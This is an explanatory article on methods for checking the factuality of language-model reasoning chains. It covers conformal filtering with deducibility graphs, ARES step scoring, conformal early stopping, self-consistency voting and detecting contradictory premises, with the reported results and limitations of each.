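A filter for reasoning has to judge each step together with the steps that support it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, define a standard for this. Let y₁ to yₙ be the claims in order, X the question, and C the background that annotators accept without argument, such as the contents of a mathematics textbook. The text is *coherently factual* if, for every i,

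$$y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\ X \text{ and } C.$$

The order of the steps matters. For example, a solution has to define a variable before using it. Cutting off a coherently factual text at any point leaves a shorter text that is also coherently factual. If the question and background are true, everything that can be deduced from them is also true, so the claims are consistent with each other.

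Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. What a solution can assume also depends on the question. It can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not when the question asks for a proof of that fact. Proofs by contradiction fit the definition awkwardly because they begin with a false supposition. A developer could rewrite the steps of such a proof as conditionals, such as "if √2 is rational, then …".

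To apply the standard, a program needs a *deducibility graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. A claim's *ancestors* are all the claims with a path of arrows leading to it. An ideal graph would also include the established truths, and a developer could keep every claim that traces back to them. The graphs in the study, which GPT-4o drew from lists of claims, are only approximate. They show what each claim depends on, but not whether it is true.

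The filter follows the rule that when it removes a claim, it also removes everything that rests on that claim. The paper's main example shows why. A line passes through the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q), and the question asks for p + q. GPT-4's solution had eight steps:

| Step | True? | Claim-by-claim filter | Filter with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
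| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2) | Yes | Removed | Kept |
| 3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| 4. So p = 8 | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| 6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| 7. So q = −16.5 | No | Removed | Removed |
| 8. So p + q = −8.5 | No | Removed | Removed |

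Both filters remove the false claims. (The correct values are q = −21.5 and p + q = −13.5.) But the claim-by-claim filter also removes step 2, so step 3 sets the slope equal to an expression that the text never introduced. Every remaining claim is true, yet the solution no longer makes sense as an argument. The filter with the graph keeps step 2 and loses only one true claim, p = 8, which no remaining step needs. Neither version answers the question. (An appendix to the paper appears to print the two outputs under each other's headings.)

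In another example, about compound interest, the claim-by-claim filter deletes the formula but keeps the sentences that explain what its letters mean.

### Calibrating over subgraphs

A developer could run the ordinary conformal filter first, then delete any claims with missing ancestors. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried this and found that it removed more claims than the target required, because the cut-off was set without allowing for the second round of deletions.

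Their main method includes those deletions in the calibration. Each claim gets a risk score, which is lower the more often the claim recurs in five fresh answers. For each labelled solution, the program starts with a strict cut-off and gradually relaxes it. At every cut-off, it keeps the claims with low enough risk, then deletes any whose ancestors are missing. A solution with n claims yields at most n + 1 versions, each containing the one before. The solution's limit is the cut-off that produces the first version that isn't coherently factual. The basic conformal procedure then uses these limits to choose one cut-off for new solutions.

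Suppose a false claim has a risk of 0.1 but rests on a claim with a risk of 0.6. A claim-by-claim filter would need a cut-off below 0.1 to remove the false claim. A filter that uses the graph removes it at any cut-off below 0.6, because it has already removed the claim's premise. The graph-based filter can therefore use a more lenient cut-off and keep more of the other claims.

One version of the method also moves each claim's risk towards the median risk of the claims that rest on it. For example, a premise's risk would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 if the claims that rest on it had a median risk of zero. This helps keep premises such as step 2, but it could also make a false premise look safer if the fresh answers repeat the same error and its consequences.

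On competition problems from the MATH collection, the method made 90% of outputs coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When the target was 85% of outputs, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. The claim-by-claim filter missed its targets when judged by the stricter standard. At the 90% target, 64% of error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with claim-by-claim filtering.

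The filtered text was also easier for a model to check. GPT-4o wrongly reported an error in 17% of the outputs filtered with the graph and 32% of those filtered claim by claim. This comparison used only cases where both outputs contained an error or neither did.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues then gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to complete them. Without a filtered solution to work from, 28% of the model's solutions contained an error.

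| Permitted error rate for the filter | Errors after completing graph-filtered text | Errors after completing claim-by-claim text |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

The graph helps at all three settings, but the advantage is large only at the strictest one. The calibration set had just 50 examples, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Where the graphs fail

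A missing arrow in the graph can leave a claim without its premise, and an unnecessary one can cause a claim to be deleted when it should have stayed. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that all ten of the GPT-4o graphs they checked met their definition of an adequate graph, but only four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o also had trouble with longer outputs that contained many claims, where a developer would most need the method.

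In theory, the guarantee holds even with bad graphs, but only if people judge the filtered versions directly, which takes many more judgments than labelling each claim once. The per-claim labels record whether a claim would be true if its ancestors were, so they rely on the graph. On MATH, filters calibrated with these labels still met their targets when people checked the outputs directly. On a second collection, FELM, calibration was slightly off, and there were no direct judgments from which to find out why.

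The method doesn't suit biographies. The researchers' graphs for them were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which claims depend on one another. A cycle could arise in the director's biography because her age follows from her birth year and appointment, but her birth year follows almost as well from her age and appointment, so the arrows have no natural direction. A biography needs a check that all three claims fit together rather than an order for them.

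### Scoring steps without relying on doubtful ones

You et al. use a different method, ARES, to estimate how sound each step is. It uses a model to estimate how likely a claim is to follow from given premises. ARES starts with the facts in the question and works through the steps in order. If a step has a 0.8 probability of following from the premises kept so far, ARES adds it to them with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it out. It repeats this process many times and averages each step's probabilities.

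Suppose step B follows from the question with probability 0.8, and step C follows with probability 0.9 given B but can't follow without it. C's score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A program that treated B as certain would give C a score of 0.9. In the earlier example of 20 steps at 0.98, the last step would score about 0.67 if no step could be supported without the one before it.

One of their tests uses artificial rules, such as "H3 → AZ", which allows a model to derive AZ from H3. The table compares ARES with a method that judges each step on all the earlier ones:

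| Step | Correct? | Judged on all earlier steps | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive H3 from VD | Yes | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Derive AZ from H3 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Derive SG from AZ, using a rule that doesn't exist | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Derive C6 from SG, using a real rule | No | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last step looks certain if one accepts SG, but nothing supports SG. ARES avoids this mistake because it never adds SG to the premises. It also scores the two correct steps at about 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 would have removed them.

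On these artificial problems, with GPT-4o-mini judging the steps, ARES had a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for asking the model to judge the whole chain at once. ARES stayed at 0.89 or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Its advantage almost disappeared on more natural reasoning. On PRMBench, ARES scored 0.640 and judging the whole chain at once scored 0.643. On DeltaBench, ARES scored 0.708 and judging each step given all earlier ones scored 0.699. You et al. explain that errors propagate less in these datasets and that annotators didn't always mark the propagated errors.

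ARES comes with a statistical guarantee, but a narrower one than conformal filtering offers. For a chain of m steps, the number of repetitions needed is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

which ensures that every estimated score is within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10 steps and both ε and δ at 0.1, that is 265 repetitions. The exact value is the average the program would reach after unlimited repetitions, so it includes any mistakes the judging model makes. If that model accepts an invalid step every time, the guarantee will confirm a high score for it.

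### Intervening before the chain is finished

Filtering a finished solution can't stop a model from building on an error. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks the risk after each step and stops when it crosses a calibrated cut-off. The risk score combines a learned estimate of the risk in the steps so far with a fixed penalty for each step. The penalty has to be large enough to make the score rise with every step. Otherwise, the score could cross the cut-off and later fall below it, so the stopping point would not be well defined.

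They calibrate on the position of the first false step in each labelled chain. The table shows how often the text before the stopping point had no false steps, and how much of the chain that text included.

| Questions | 90% target: free of false steps / steps kept | 95% target: free of false steps / steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% / 34.8% | 94.3% / 21.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.1% / 26.9% | 95.3% / 18.1% |
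| General knowledge | 89.9% / 25.3% | 94.8% / 13.9% |

The coverage is close to the targets, but at the 90% target the text contains only about a quarter to a third of the steps, far less than Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept on MATH. The two experiments used different set-ups, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, stopping at a doubtful step loses every later step, including any that don't depend on it.

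Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, under which the output includes every true step in at least 90% of cases but may include false ones. These outputs contained about half a false step on average. The guarantee can preserve useful work but doesn't prevent contradictions.

In another test, models used the risk score to decide when to rethink a solution. The paper reports an average improvement in reasoning accuracy of 18.77%, but it calculates this as the share of wrong answers that rethinking corrected minus the share of right answers that it spoiled. Accuracy can fall even when this difference is positive. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, rethinking corrected 43% of wrong answers and spoiled 16% of right ones, which would lower accuracy to about 76% if the model had been right 80% of the time. The researchers also judged answers against a reference that came from further rethinking,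 so "right" here means agreement with that reference.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* describes a system that checks each new statement against physical laws and the statements already verified. If a statement fails, the system returns to the verified statements and generates a different continuation instead of stopping. In one example, about an object on a slope, the system rejects the model's statement that the normal force does work.

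With a 90% target, 91.7% of its output reportedly met the standard for scientific validity. It answered 50.1% of the questions correctly on PhyX, a set of physics problems, compared with 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1. (The paper gives GPT-4's score as both 45.8% and 43.5%.) Valid statements evidently don't ensure a correct answer. A model that keeps retrying may also eventually produce a false statement that the checker accepts, so a developer has to calibrate the whole procedure, including the retries.

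### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency voting, which picks the most common final answer from several attempts, works well when the attempts tend not to make the same errors. In the earlier yes/no example, a single 20-step chain gives the right answer with probability 0.83. If five chains err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.96.

After the vote, each chain is still sound with probability 0.67, and about one in five of the chains that reach the right answer contains an error (0.17/0.83). Zhang and colleagues saw this in practice when models prompted to think step by step sometimes reached right answers through invalid reasoning. Two chains can also give the same answer but contradict each other about an intermediate value, and a single chain can contradict itself and still reach the majority answer.

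A vote among reasoning chains is evidence only for the final answer, not for the steps that led to it. This matters if a developer shows users one of the winning chains as an explanation. Checking the steps of the winning chains and showing the chain with the best score would be safer, though it takes more computation.

### When the premises contradict one another

A model can reason correctly from each premise and still miss that the premises conflict. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested this in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* by giving 16 open models rules about meaningless names. A typical problem states that X₀ is true, that X₀ implies X₁, X₁ implies X₂, and so on up to X₅, but also that X₂ is false. It then asks whether X₅ is true. The model can answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and the researchers count only "Indeterminate" as correct.

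The contradiction involves four statements (X₀, the first two rules and the denial of X₂), so a pairwise check would miss it.

| Models | Trials per model | Answered "Indeterminate" |
|---|---|---|
| Five small instruction-tuned models | 40 | 0% |
| Two larger instruction-tuned models | 320 | 0% and 0.3% |
| Eight reasoning models | 40 | 7.5% to 72.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (small-model test) | 7 | 71.4% |

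The reasoning models, which can write out long reasoning before answering, did better than the others, but none was reliable. The scores are uncertain because there were few trials; the best, 72.5%, has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 84%. Moving the contradiction from the beginning of the problem to the end helped some models and hurt others.

Most models did very well on chains of up to 128 steps without a contradiction, but the right answer to all of those questions was "True". A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on them and 0% on the chains with a contradiction, which is close to what the instruction-tuned models did. Some scored lower when the problem included many irrelevant rules, so they weren't simply giving the same answer every time, but the test can't fully separate reasoning over long chains from a preference for "True".

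The prompt also didn't tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, "True" is a defensible answer. The instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, which left them little room to notice the problem. Islam and colleagues didn't test leading commercial models, so the results don't show how well those models would do. A developer who wants a model to stop when premises conflict should at least say so in the prompt, and can use a logic solver to check premises that are easy to formalize.
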